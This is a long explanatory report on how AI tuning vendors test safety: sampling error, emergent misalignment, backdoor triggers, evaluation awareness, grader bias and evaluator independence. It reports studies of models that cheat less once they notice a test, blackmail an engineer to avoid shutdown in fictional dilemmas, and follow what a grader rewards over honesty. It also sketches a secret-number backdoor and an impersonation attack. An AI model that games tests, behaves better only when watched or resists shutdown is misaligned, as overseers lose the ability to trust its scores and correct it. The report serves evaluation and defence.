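All the checkpoints answered the same 440 prompts, so the 9-point gap came from randomness in the training and the answers, not from an unlucky selection of prompts. Even if the checkpoints had answered separate sets of prompts, sampling error would be an unlikely explanation for a gap that wide. The usual margin of error is about 4 points for a score near 0.78 on 440 prompts, and about 5.5 points for the difference between two such scores. This was the widest gap in the study, so most clients should expect a smaller one.

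The 4-point margin describes how much the score might change if the vendor replaced the prompts with similar ones. It doesn't cover a new training run. If the bank wants to know whether one finished model is safe enough, the vendor should test that exact model several times, and training runs with other seeds don't matter. The vendor needs to test models trained with several seeds if it claims that its data or method preserves safety, or if it plans to tune the model again every few months.

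In either case the vendor should run the starting and tuned models on the same prompts. Suppose the bank's starting model answers 66 of 440 harmful requests (15%) and the tuned model answers 88 (20%). If the vendor had used different prompts for each model, the 5-point rise would have a margin of about 5 points and could be chance. With the same prompts, it can count the changes:

| | Tuned model answers | Tuned model refuses |
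|---|---|---|
| Starting model answers | 58 | 8 |
| Starting model refuses | 30 | 344 |

Let $b$ be the 30 new failures, $c$ the 8 failures that disappeared, and $n$ the number of prompts. The rise is $(b-c)/n$, and its margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{38-22^2/440}}{440} \approx 0.027$$

The rise is 5 points, give or take 2.7, so tuning has very probably made this model less safe. The vendor also has a list of 30 prompts to investigate. In an afternoon, people can check the 38 changed answers in case the model judge reacted only to the tuned model's new style.

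Running every prompt five times makes the comparison less sensitive to chance. A prompt that produces a harmful answer in one of five tries counts as 0.2 of a failure. The vendor should report such prompts separately, because a user could get the harmful answer by repeating the prompt.

For a claim about the tuning method, suppose five seeds give harmfulness scores of 17%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 23%. Their standard deviation is 2.2 points. If a rival method varies as much and the vendor runs each method once, the difference between them has a margin of

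$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2.2 \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

even with an unlimited supply of prompts. Five runs of each method reduce this to about 3 points. The vendor should report all the runs. If it delivers the safest of the five, it should retest that one on new prompts, as it would the best of several variants in an A/B test.

Five tuning runs needn't be expensive. Fraser and colleagues paid $17 or $38 for each GPT-4o-mini run in 2025, depending on the dataset. Tuning a large model costs more, but five runs should often be affordable compared with the price of the preference data.

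### Narrow tuning with broad effects

A model can pass every test in the subject it was tuned on and still behave badly in others. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after training on a narrow task. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Researchers now commonly produce the effect by tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models, each tuned on one of these fields, that gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on 168 prompts from outside their training. If each unrelated prompt has a 27% chance of drawing a misaligned answer, ten prompts have a 96% chance of drawing at least one. But a vendor that writes its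 test from the same specification as the tuning data may not include any unrelated prompts.

Preference data from one field can lead reward models, which score answers during RLHF, to prefer harmful answers in other fields. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on reward models tuned with 1,000 pairs from one field in which the harmful answer won. In seven other fields, one of these models went from never preferring the harmful answer to preferring it in 86% to 97% of cases. Pairs that rewarded politeness had no such effect. An assistant trained against the damaged reward model could pick up its preferences, but this result shows only that the scores changed.

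The pairs in that experiment were deliberately harmful, whereas a vendor's mistakes would normally be milder and mixed with good judgements. It is unclear how many honest mistakes would cause the same damage. The risk is more serious if raters share a misconception, such as a belief that a good financial adviser always recommends a bold investment. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk when the grader is wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), rewarding a model for incorrect answers on narrow tasks also produced misalignment outside those tasks.

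A model can give a low rate of misaligned answers even when its tuning data is harmless. *Position* (2026) describes a model tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, in which 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. That is as high as some published rates for models tuned on deliberately bad data. To find out whether its preference pairs contain something harmful, a vendor would need to tune a second copy of the model on harmless data of similar size and compare the two. The bank should care about a 6% rate whatever the cause, provided people agree with the judge about those answers.

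A good score before tuning offers little protection against misalignment afterward. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that started with much lower rates of misalignment still became misaligned after narrow harmful tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites research showing several quick ways to reverse the misalignment, but the vendor has to find it first.

### Triggers and rare failures

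Some faults appear only when a prompt contains a particular feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues list backdoors of this kind among the more direct ways to make a model unsafe. Suppose someone has tampered with the bank's tuning data so that the assistant skips its identity check whenever a message contains one particular eight-digit number. Testers who try 1,000 random eight-digit numbers would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. The model would behave normally in every other test, so a larger benchmark would only make its good score more precise.

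A trigger can also arise by accident. If one careless team rated all the Polish conversations and always preferred answers that approved a refund, the assistant might become too generous with refunds, but only in Polish. Finding this would require testing in each language, though a modest test would be enough. Vendors can search for accidental triggers by splitting results by language, date, customer type and message format. They have little chance of finding a secret code by testing answers alone, so the client also needs to know who could edit the training data.

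Low-probability failures have no distinguishing feature that testers can look for. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, a tuned Llama model was given the same prompt twice, asking for abuse about Asian students. It criticised the user the first time and produced xenophobic abuse the second. A tester who tried the prompt only once could have recorded either result.

Suppose the bank's assistant gives a seriously harmful answer in one of every 20,000 ordinary conversations. A test of 440 such conversations has about a 2% chance of including a failure. At 10,000 conversations a day, the assistant would fail once every two days on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in advance, the vendor would need to run about 60,000 conversations and have a grader that recognised the failure.

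The live A/B test with 13,500 customers in each group would have roughly an even chance of including one such failure, assuming one conversation per customer. One failure wouldn't visibly change the complaint rate, so staff would have to find it by reading complaints and logs. Red teaming can do better when testers guess what causes the failures, because a failure that is rare in ordinary use may be common for one type of request.

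Average scores can also improve while the worst answers get worse. GPT-4o-mini refused more unsafe requests after tuning, but one tuned version wrote a threat to kill somebody for voting. Fraser and colleagues did not see this from the starting model. A report should include the most harmful answers as well as the overall rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It makes a test misleading if the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

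peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line changed it only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, a tester who had included the line would have had a much better impression of Fable 5.2 than one who had left it out.

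Anthropic has also looked for awareness of testing inside its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge using readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company reported little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model act better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other safety scores.

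A vendor can run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. A large gap between the two sets of results is a clear warning, but a small one is less reassuring because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Real requests from the bank's customers make better test material than tidy invented ones. A live A/B test is the hardest of the three services for a model to recognise as a test, because the customers are real.

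If a model behaves differently after release, the bank has to catch the problem by monitoring the model. Monitoring may be getting harder for the most capable systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The study behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

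These findings concern frontier models, mostly working as agents on long tasks. A small model that answers questions about card payments may be unable to recognise a test. A bank that tunes a large commercial model has more reason to worry, because the tuned model may keep any ability it had to do so.

### Training towards the test

Tuning can also improve a test score without fixing the fault the test was meant to detect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

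The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%. But training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The team concluded that this training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

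Another dataset, in which a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave careful advice, worked better with far less text. The model trained on it matched the best result on the dilemmas without being trained on them, and also did better in the audits. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they don't show that a small model would learn as much from advice.

When the same vendor tunes and tests a model of any size, the model's score can improve while it remains vulnerable to other kinds of deception. Suppose red teamers get past a bank assistant's identity check by pretending to be a customer's daughter. The vendor adds preference pairs that favour refusing the daughter, then tests the assistant with people posing as sons, nephews and neighbours. The score improves, but a fraudster who pretends to be a bank employee may still succeed. The final test should therefore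 include kinds of deception that the tuning team has never seen, not just new wording.

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer's wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

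The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They gave one copy synthetic documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy got documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The team then tested both copies on a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

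| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke it when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. It would have looked trustworthy in a test where it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. The checkpoints were not finished products, and safety training might have changed the result. The experiment also involved extensive reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about a small model after one round of DPO.

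When a vendor tunes a capable model by reinforcement learning, though, the judge and rubric used in training are a poor choice for grading the final test. A model that had learned to serve customers well would probably score high, but so would one that had only learned to satisfy that judge. As in A/B testing, the bank would learn more from a measure that played no part in training.

### Which service finds which failure

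These judgements assume a competent vendor, a few hundred prompts or comparisons, and a live A/B test of the size described above. "Likely" means the ordinary service should reveal the fault. "Only if" introduces a condition the client should look for in the vendor's report.

| Failure | Red teaming | Benchmarking | A/B testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss of refusals | Likely | Only if the test includes harmful requests | Not found |
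| Loss of a few points | Only if both models face the same attacks, several times each | Only if both models answer the same harmful requests, several times each | Not found |
| Emergent misalignment | Only if testers leave the subject of the tuning | Only if it includes unrelated questions | Only if raters see unrelated prompts and can mark both answers as harmful |
| Behaviour with a secret trigger | Only if testers have a clue to the trigger | Not found | Not found |
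| Failure in one of 20,000 ordinary conversations | Only if testers guess the cause and repeat their attempts | Not found | Only if a live test happens to include one and staff read the logs |
| Better behaviour under test | Only if the vendor compares runs with and without signs of a test | Only if the vendor makes the same comparison | Only if a live test measures the behaviour that earlier tests measured |
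| Training towards the test | Only if testers use new kinds of attack | Only if new items differ in kind as well as wording | Only if the measure played no part in tuning |

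## Measured bias when the same people or models train and judge

A vendor can unintentionally favour a model it tuned. Its tuning and testing teams may use the same prompts, raters or model judge, and each kind of overlap can raise the tuned model's score. Researchers have studied all three, and the measured effects range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

### The same prompts

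A vendor that has worked on customer support for years probably has a large stock of prompts, and its staff may use it for both training and judging models. Overlap can also arise unintentionally, because people keep asking the same things. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations they received through Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. They found that 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

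In their fine-tuning experiment, a 30% share of Chatbot Arena data produced almost three-quarters of the gain on ArenaHard that a 70% share did. Scores on MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly.

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI split its customers' prompts by user when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so that nobody with prompts in the training data also had prompts in the test. A bank could split its real requests by customer in the same way, since a person's second complaint often resembles the first.

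### The same raters

InstructGPT also provides the best evidence on human raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. This team wrote example answers, ranked the model's outputs for training, then carried out the main evaluations. To find out whether the model had merely learned the team's tastes, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. The second group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3.

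In another check, OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. They had learned some of those raters' personal quirks, but this accounted for less than three percentage points of accuracy.

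That is reassuring about individual raters but less so about vendors, because the second group came from the same suppliers as the first. If a supplier's recruitment or training gives its workers similar preferences, both groups would share them. The improvement was also large, with the original group preferring the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A bias of a few points couldn't have reversed that result, but it could easily decide a comparison between two versions of a bank's assistant.

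The overlap can matter much more when people write the test questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets that identified who wrote each question. They tuned BERT, an early language model, on questions by some writers and tested it on questions by others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split for all five groups of new writers they tried. Results on a second dataset were mixed, and differences were small on the third, which had over 400,000 examples.

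To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues moved a few of a productive writer's questions into the training data. In the first two datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the earlier errors came mostly from BERT's lack of exposure to the writer's habits. Current models are far more capable and probably depend less on such habits. Still, a vendor can follow the researchers' advice at little cost by having different people write the training and test items.

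Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which two vendors each tune a model and both vendors' raters then judge both models. Such an experiment would settle whether human raters prefer the model their own vendor tuned. Lambert lists a related open question, whether repeated labelling changes raters' own preferences. Such a change could affect SEAL Showdown, whose voters come from Scale AI's pool of data workers. The leaderboard policies in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) restrict data sharing but include no rule about voters who have helped to train one of the models.

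### Two imaginary vendors

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini ran a version of this experiment with language models in place of people. They imagined two companies, Alpha and Beta, that both sell training data and rank models. GPT-4o stood in for Alpha's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Beta's. The two models had almost equal Chatbot Arena ratings at the time, so neither company's experts were obviously better.

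Bansal and Maini tuned two copies of a small Mistral model, one on 10,000 instructions answered by GPT-4o (model A) and the other on 10,000 answered by Claude (model B). Both models then answered 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public test, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every prompt. The published counts cover 803 of the prompts.

| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B | Elo of A | Elo of B |
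|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.68%) | 396 (49.32%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.10%) | 489 (60.90%) | 959 | 1040 |

A client who asked Alpha would hear that the models were about equal, while Beta would report a clear win for model B. Bansal and Maini measure each judge's self-bias by taking the gap between the two judges' votes for its model and dividing by their combined votes for it:

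$$\text{GPT-4o: } \frac{407-314}{407+314} = 12.90\% \qquad \text{Claude: } \frac{489-396}{489+396} = 10.51\%$$

They suggest that these figures may differ because the two judges work differently. That can't be the reason, because the gap is 93 votes in both cases. Any vote that model A loses goes to model B, so the two gaps must be equal. GPT-4o's percentage is higher only because model A received fewer votes overall.

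The 93 votes are 11.6% of 803, so the judges differ by 11.6 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error is about 5 points. But the experiment doesn't reveal which judge is biased. Let $q$ be the share of comparisons that model B would win before a neutral judge, and let $b_G$ and $b_C$ be the number of points by which GPT-4o and Claude favour their own models. Then

$$q - b_G = 49.3, \qquad q + b_C = 60.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_G + b_C = 11.6$$

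There are two equations and three unknowns, so very different explanations fit equally well:

| Assumption | GPT-4o's bias | Claude's bias | Model B's true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only GPT-4o is biased | 11.6 points | 0 | 60.9% |
| Both are equally biased | 5.8 points | 5.8 points | 55.1% |
| Only Claude is biased | 0 | 11.6 points | 49.3% |

If the bias is equal, model B really is better, and GPT-4o rated the two as even only because it favors model A. A third judge unconnected to either model would have helped to decide between these explanations.

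It is also uncertain how well the result applies to human vendors. GPT-4o writes in a fairly consistent style, which a small model can pick up from 10,000 examples, whereas a vendor's hundreds of raters write in many styles. The experiment also trained the model on answers to copy, not on preferences between answers. However, Bansal and Maini called their set-up the mildest form of the problem because the imaginary companies shared no test prompts with their clients, though they saw no sign of the effect in Scale AI's actual SEAL rankings.

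### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind. Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a model too highly because the judge is related to whatever produced the model's training data. The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, tuned two small models on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the tuned models.

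Their preference leakage score is the average of the two self-bias percentages that Bansal and Maini calculated, so the earlier experiment would score 11.7%. When the tuned models are evenly matched, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points.

| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral 7B | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
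| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. If each judge has a fixed bias towards the model tuned on its own answers, and a pair's score is roughly the sum of its two judges' biases, then for the Mistral models Gemini's bias is about 20 points, GPT-4o's is about 4, and Llama's is slightly negative. The high scores may therefore mainly reflect Gemini's bias. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may rate similar writing highly, in which case their near-zero score would reflect that similarity and wouldn't show that either is neutral.

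Leakage was generally lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that produced the data. For the Mistral models, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the answers came from a closely related model rather than the judge itself, as with GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with older related models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in answers from other sources also reduced the score, but Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

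The DPO result matters most for preference tuning because the large models only chose between pairs of answers, as a vendor's raters do. The average score was 5.2%, and much of that could be chance, since the two tests used only 500 and 805 prompts. A model seems to pick up a judge's taste far more strongly by copying the judge's answers than by learning from the judge's choices between answers. A client therefore has more reason for caution if its vendor's raters, or a model they used, wrote the preferred answers.

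The judges favoured their own students even though, when asked to identify those students' answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small classifier could tell which of three tuned models had written an answer 82% of the time, so the training data had clearly affected how the models wrote. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run, and the Llama and Gemini score from 18.8% to 14.6%.

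### How much self-preference survives a retest

A model judge may also favour answers it wrote itself. This matters if a vendor offers a tuned version of a model and uses the original to grade it. Many of the large effects reported in early studies have not held up.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these studies with a comparison that separates self-preference from guessing. A judge that gets a mathematics problem wrong, for example, may choose its own answer over a correct one because it can't solve the problem and is guessing. The team therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They counted as self-preference only the votes the judge's own answer received beyond those the replacement received.

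On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the effect, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong answers 28% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured its own by 20 points. The results for open-ended tasks are less certain because the team relied on other language models to decide which answer was better.

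Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges had a smaller but consistent bias towards models from their own family. Each of four open model families judged every pairing, for a total of 9,312 judgements, and no judge assessed its own answers. Qwen's answers were generally stronger, so every judge tended to favour them. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others does not account for this, and made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair.

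The team then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, as Bansal and Maini had done. Each of Bansal and Maini's two judges was related to one of the models, but here two unrelated judges also assessed every pair of answers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three families. For Qwen, the figures were 62.0% and 54.4%. Each judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points, and the average across the four families was 6.7 points. Accounting for blind human judgements barely changed the result, though the human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

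These results are compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues. The bias is real, often less than ten points, and varies a lot between models. One likely cause is familiarity: the judges in Awuni's study predicted text from related models more easily, which accounted statistically for 61% of the family effect. Familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference on coding tasks when it compared only highly predictable answers.

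A judge from another company isn't necessarily neutral either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, whoever had made those models. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and a link remained after controlling for accuracy.

### Which remedies work

Some obvious precautions do very little to reduce this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names didn't help, as the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the bias either. In Roytburg's retest, asking the judge to reason before deciding gave inconsistent results and often increased the bias of Qwen models.

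Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce this bias, using answers that people had already judged. Without any remedy, GPT-4 wrongly sided with models trained on its output 17.8 points more often than it wrongly sided against them. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference to 15.6 points, while changing the instructions or paraphrasing the answers slightly increased it. Only correcting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it by a large amount, to 7.3 points.

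Correcting for style can also change a ranking. In SEAL Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won only 20% of the time. When Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth. Such an adjustment does not correct for features that were not measured.

A more general remedy is to have an unrelated judge repeat the evaluation. Three studies from 2026 did this after training or optimising with one judge:

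- *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards from a Gemini judge. A GPT judge saw a smaller improvement, from 0.772 to 0.795 on a scale up to 1. The team generated new answers for the second judge, so the difference may not come from the judge alone.
- In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), two judges that had played no part in training ranked three models in the original order on quality in every test. On win rate, they did so in seven of eight tests.
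- *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a gain of 0.069 from a related judge and 0.129 from an unrelated one. It covered only 12 tasks and changed the agent's prompt, not the model itself.

Overlap between training and judging therefore doesn't always inflate a score. A vendor can check whether it has by paying for a second set of judgements. The vendor should show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, because order can affect the verdict more than model family does. In Awuni's study, swapping the two answers reversed the verdict 55% of the time.

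Mixed panels can help, but the results depend on which model families are included. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the families on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four equally. In Bansal and Maini's experiment, each judge was related to one of the models, so averaging the two judges would cancel their biases if these were equal.

A bank that compares its tuned model with its starting model doesn't have this advantage. The vendor's judge may be related to the tuning data but not to the starting model, so its bias would favour only the tuned model. If that bias is 5.8 points and the two models are equally good, the tuned model will win about 55.8% of the time, close to the 55% in the earlier example of 400 comparisons. Averaging the judge's verdicts with those of two neutral judges would cut the bias to about 1.9 points, and leaving out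 the vendor's judge would remove it.

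## The argument over whether a tuning vendor can evaluate its own work

A vendor that hires new raters and switches to an unrelated model judge can still make more money if the bank likes the result. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected to a similar practice across the AI industry, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". NTIA, a US government agency, takes a milder position in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It considers both self-assessment and independent evaluation important, but self-assessment unlikely to be enough.

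### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator is financially independent if its findings don't affect its earnings, including those from later contracts. It is organisationally independent if nobody responsible for the model owns the evaluator or manages its testers. It is methodologically independent if it chooses the prompts, graders and pass mark without pressure from anyone with a stake. It is free to publish if it can give its findings, good or bad, to the people who will rely on them.

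An evaluator can have one kind and lack another. A contract can change most of these positions, but the usual ones are roughly as follows:

| Case | Financial | Organisational | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor tests its own tuning | Low, because the result affects its tuning income | Low, even if separate teams do the two jobs | The vendor chooses, but has a stake | The client controls what outsiders see |
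| A vendor tests a customer's model that it didn't tune | Medium, because it has no past work to defend but may have repairs to sell | High | The vendor and client share the choices | The client controls it |
| A client runs a model developer's testing tool | Low when the tool compares the owner's models with rivals' | The owner's staff maintain the tool, and the client's staff run it | High if the client can read and change the code | The client controls it |
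| A developer pays an outside firm | Medium, because the firm may want more work | High | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should set their own metrics and criteria for success, because a company could otherwise have them confirm the result of a test it already knew it would pass. That freedom helps only if the evaluator has no stake in the result, and a vendor that chooses the tests for its own tuning does have one.

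An outside firm can still depend on the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that a firm may still soften its findings to keep future work or access to future models. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees can count as a threat to independence. They suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are few leading developers to audit.

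Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it reviews. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no money for reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the text of its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much the limits mattered.

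### The case against

The argument against bundled evaluation has four premises:

1. The vendor earns money from tuning.
2. The test result affects how much it earns.
3. The vendor has discretion over the test items, the raters and the reporting.
4. The client can't easily check how the vendor used that discretion.

If all four are true, the client should expect the results to be biased in the vendor's financial interest, by an amount the client can't estimate. This can happen without fraud, because a project manager who makes dozens of close calls may sincerely find the convenient answer more convincing each time.

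Every professional evaluator earns money from somebody, which is an objection to the first premise, but a firm that only tests has no tuning of its own to defend. Suppose the bank pays a vendor $500,000 for preference data and $50,000 to test the tuned model. If the bank is unhappy with the tuning, the vendor could lose a $500,000 renewal, while a firm hired only for the test risks its $50,000 fee.

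The vendor might answer the second premise by charging the same fee for the test whatever the result. This is better than a bonus for a high score, but the vendor still knows that the bank will read the result before deciding whether to renew the tuning contract. Invoicing separately for testing and tuning also won't help much if the person who signs the test report earns commission on tuning sales.

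The third premise looks weaker if the client fixes the method in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which evaluators write down the questions, metrics and criteria for success before seeing any results. The bank could settle how to count ties, for example. But the plan can't cover everything. During the test, somebody will have to decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as harmful, whether to exclude a careless rater, and whether a software fault justifies rerunning a batch. The vendor may also have written the plan.

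The fourth premise is the easiest for a client to change. The bank's staff use the assistant every day and will quickly notice if its tone is wrong. They are much less likely to notice a small drop in refusals or a failure in one of 20,000 conversations, and the vendor may have received its final payment before they do. But a client that receives the raw data can regrade a random sample of answers, which takes far less work than repeating the whole test, and then it doesn't have to take every judgement on trust.

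The argument gives reason to expect that a vendor's evaluation will favor its own tuning, but not by how much. The experiments on shared prompts, raters and judges didn't involve a tuning contract, so they can't show how much bias a commercial motive would add.

### When a bad result sells more tuning

A vendor can gain from a low score as well as a high one. Before it sells any tuning, a test that finds serious faults helps it make the sale. After the tuning, the vendor wants to show that the model improved, but a few remaining faults could justify another round.

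In Appen's 2025 case study, a testing contract grew into tuning and red teaming work. Appen stood to gain from finding faults in the models, but nothing in its account suggests that it exaggerated them, and the client may have bought more because the first job was useful.

Appen calls itself "the independent auditor for model trust, safety, and regulatory compliance". Its bias-testing service also includes designing data to repair the model, "not just a report of what is wrong". Brundage and colleagues call for a strict boundary between assurance and other work, such as consulting. By that standard, Appen isn't independent of a client that buys both an audit and tuning, though it could be independent of one that buys only an audit, provided neither side expects the audit to lead to a tuning contract.

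The two incentives can both inflate the gain in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the bank's starting model truly handles 60% of requests well and the tuned model handles 66%. The vendor tests the starting model in March, while it is trying to sell the tuning, and the tuned model in June, when it wants to show results. If strict or generous judgement calls can move each score by three points, the vendor may report 57% and then 69%, a gain of 12 points instead of the true 6.

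The vendor can prevent most of this by keeping the March answers and having new graders mark them alongside the June answers. The answers should be in random order and without the models' names, so that the graders are equally strict with both sets. A test that reports only the tuned model's score doesn't give the bank this protection.

### The case for bundling

The vendor probably knows more than anyone else about how the tuned model fails. Its raters may have spent weeks reading the model's answers, including some too strange to appear in any standard test, and an outside firm might spend half its budget learning the same things. NTIA accepts that self-assessment benefits from this kind of access, and judged in 2024 that companies' internal evaluations were generally more mature than independent ones.

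A vendor that tests its own models can also fix them faster. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to attack and harden its own models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers the system too effective to release. OpenAI could hardly have given GPT-Red to every outside tester, but it could train on each successful attack immediately. Because GPT-Red is secret, outsiders can't run it to check the published results.

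A small client may have to choose between a test by its tuning vendor and no test at all. A second company needs its own contract, security review and access to confidential data. Suppose a small bank has $50,000 for testing. Its tuning vendor can run the tests for that amount, but a new firm would charge $100,000 because it has to learn the system first. The vendor's test is still much better than nothing, as long as the bank remembers that the vendor has an interest in the result.

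Vendors can also be more candid in private tests. Some industry groups told NTIA that forcing companies to publish their self-assessments would make those assessments less thorough. The groups represent companies that would rather not publish, but the point is plausible. A vendor's staff may search harder for embarrassing failures if the results will go to an engineer who can fix the problems rather than to the press.

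Vendors also have reputations to protect. Let $V$ be the vendor's profit if the bank renews, $\Delta$ the increase in the chance of renewal that a flattering report would bring, $d$ the chance that somebody discovers the distortion, and $L$ the resulting loss of business. A vendor that cares only about profit gains from distorting the report when

$$\Delta V > dL$$

If $V$ is $200,000 and $\Delta$ is 20 percentage points, the expected gain is $40,000. If discovery would cost the vendor $2 million, honesty is more profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 2%. Reputation could therefore protect clients well if they check a sample, but hardly at all if nobody checks. It also works better against deliberate distortion than against unconscious bias, because people don't weigh the consequences of a bias they haven't noticed.

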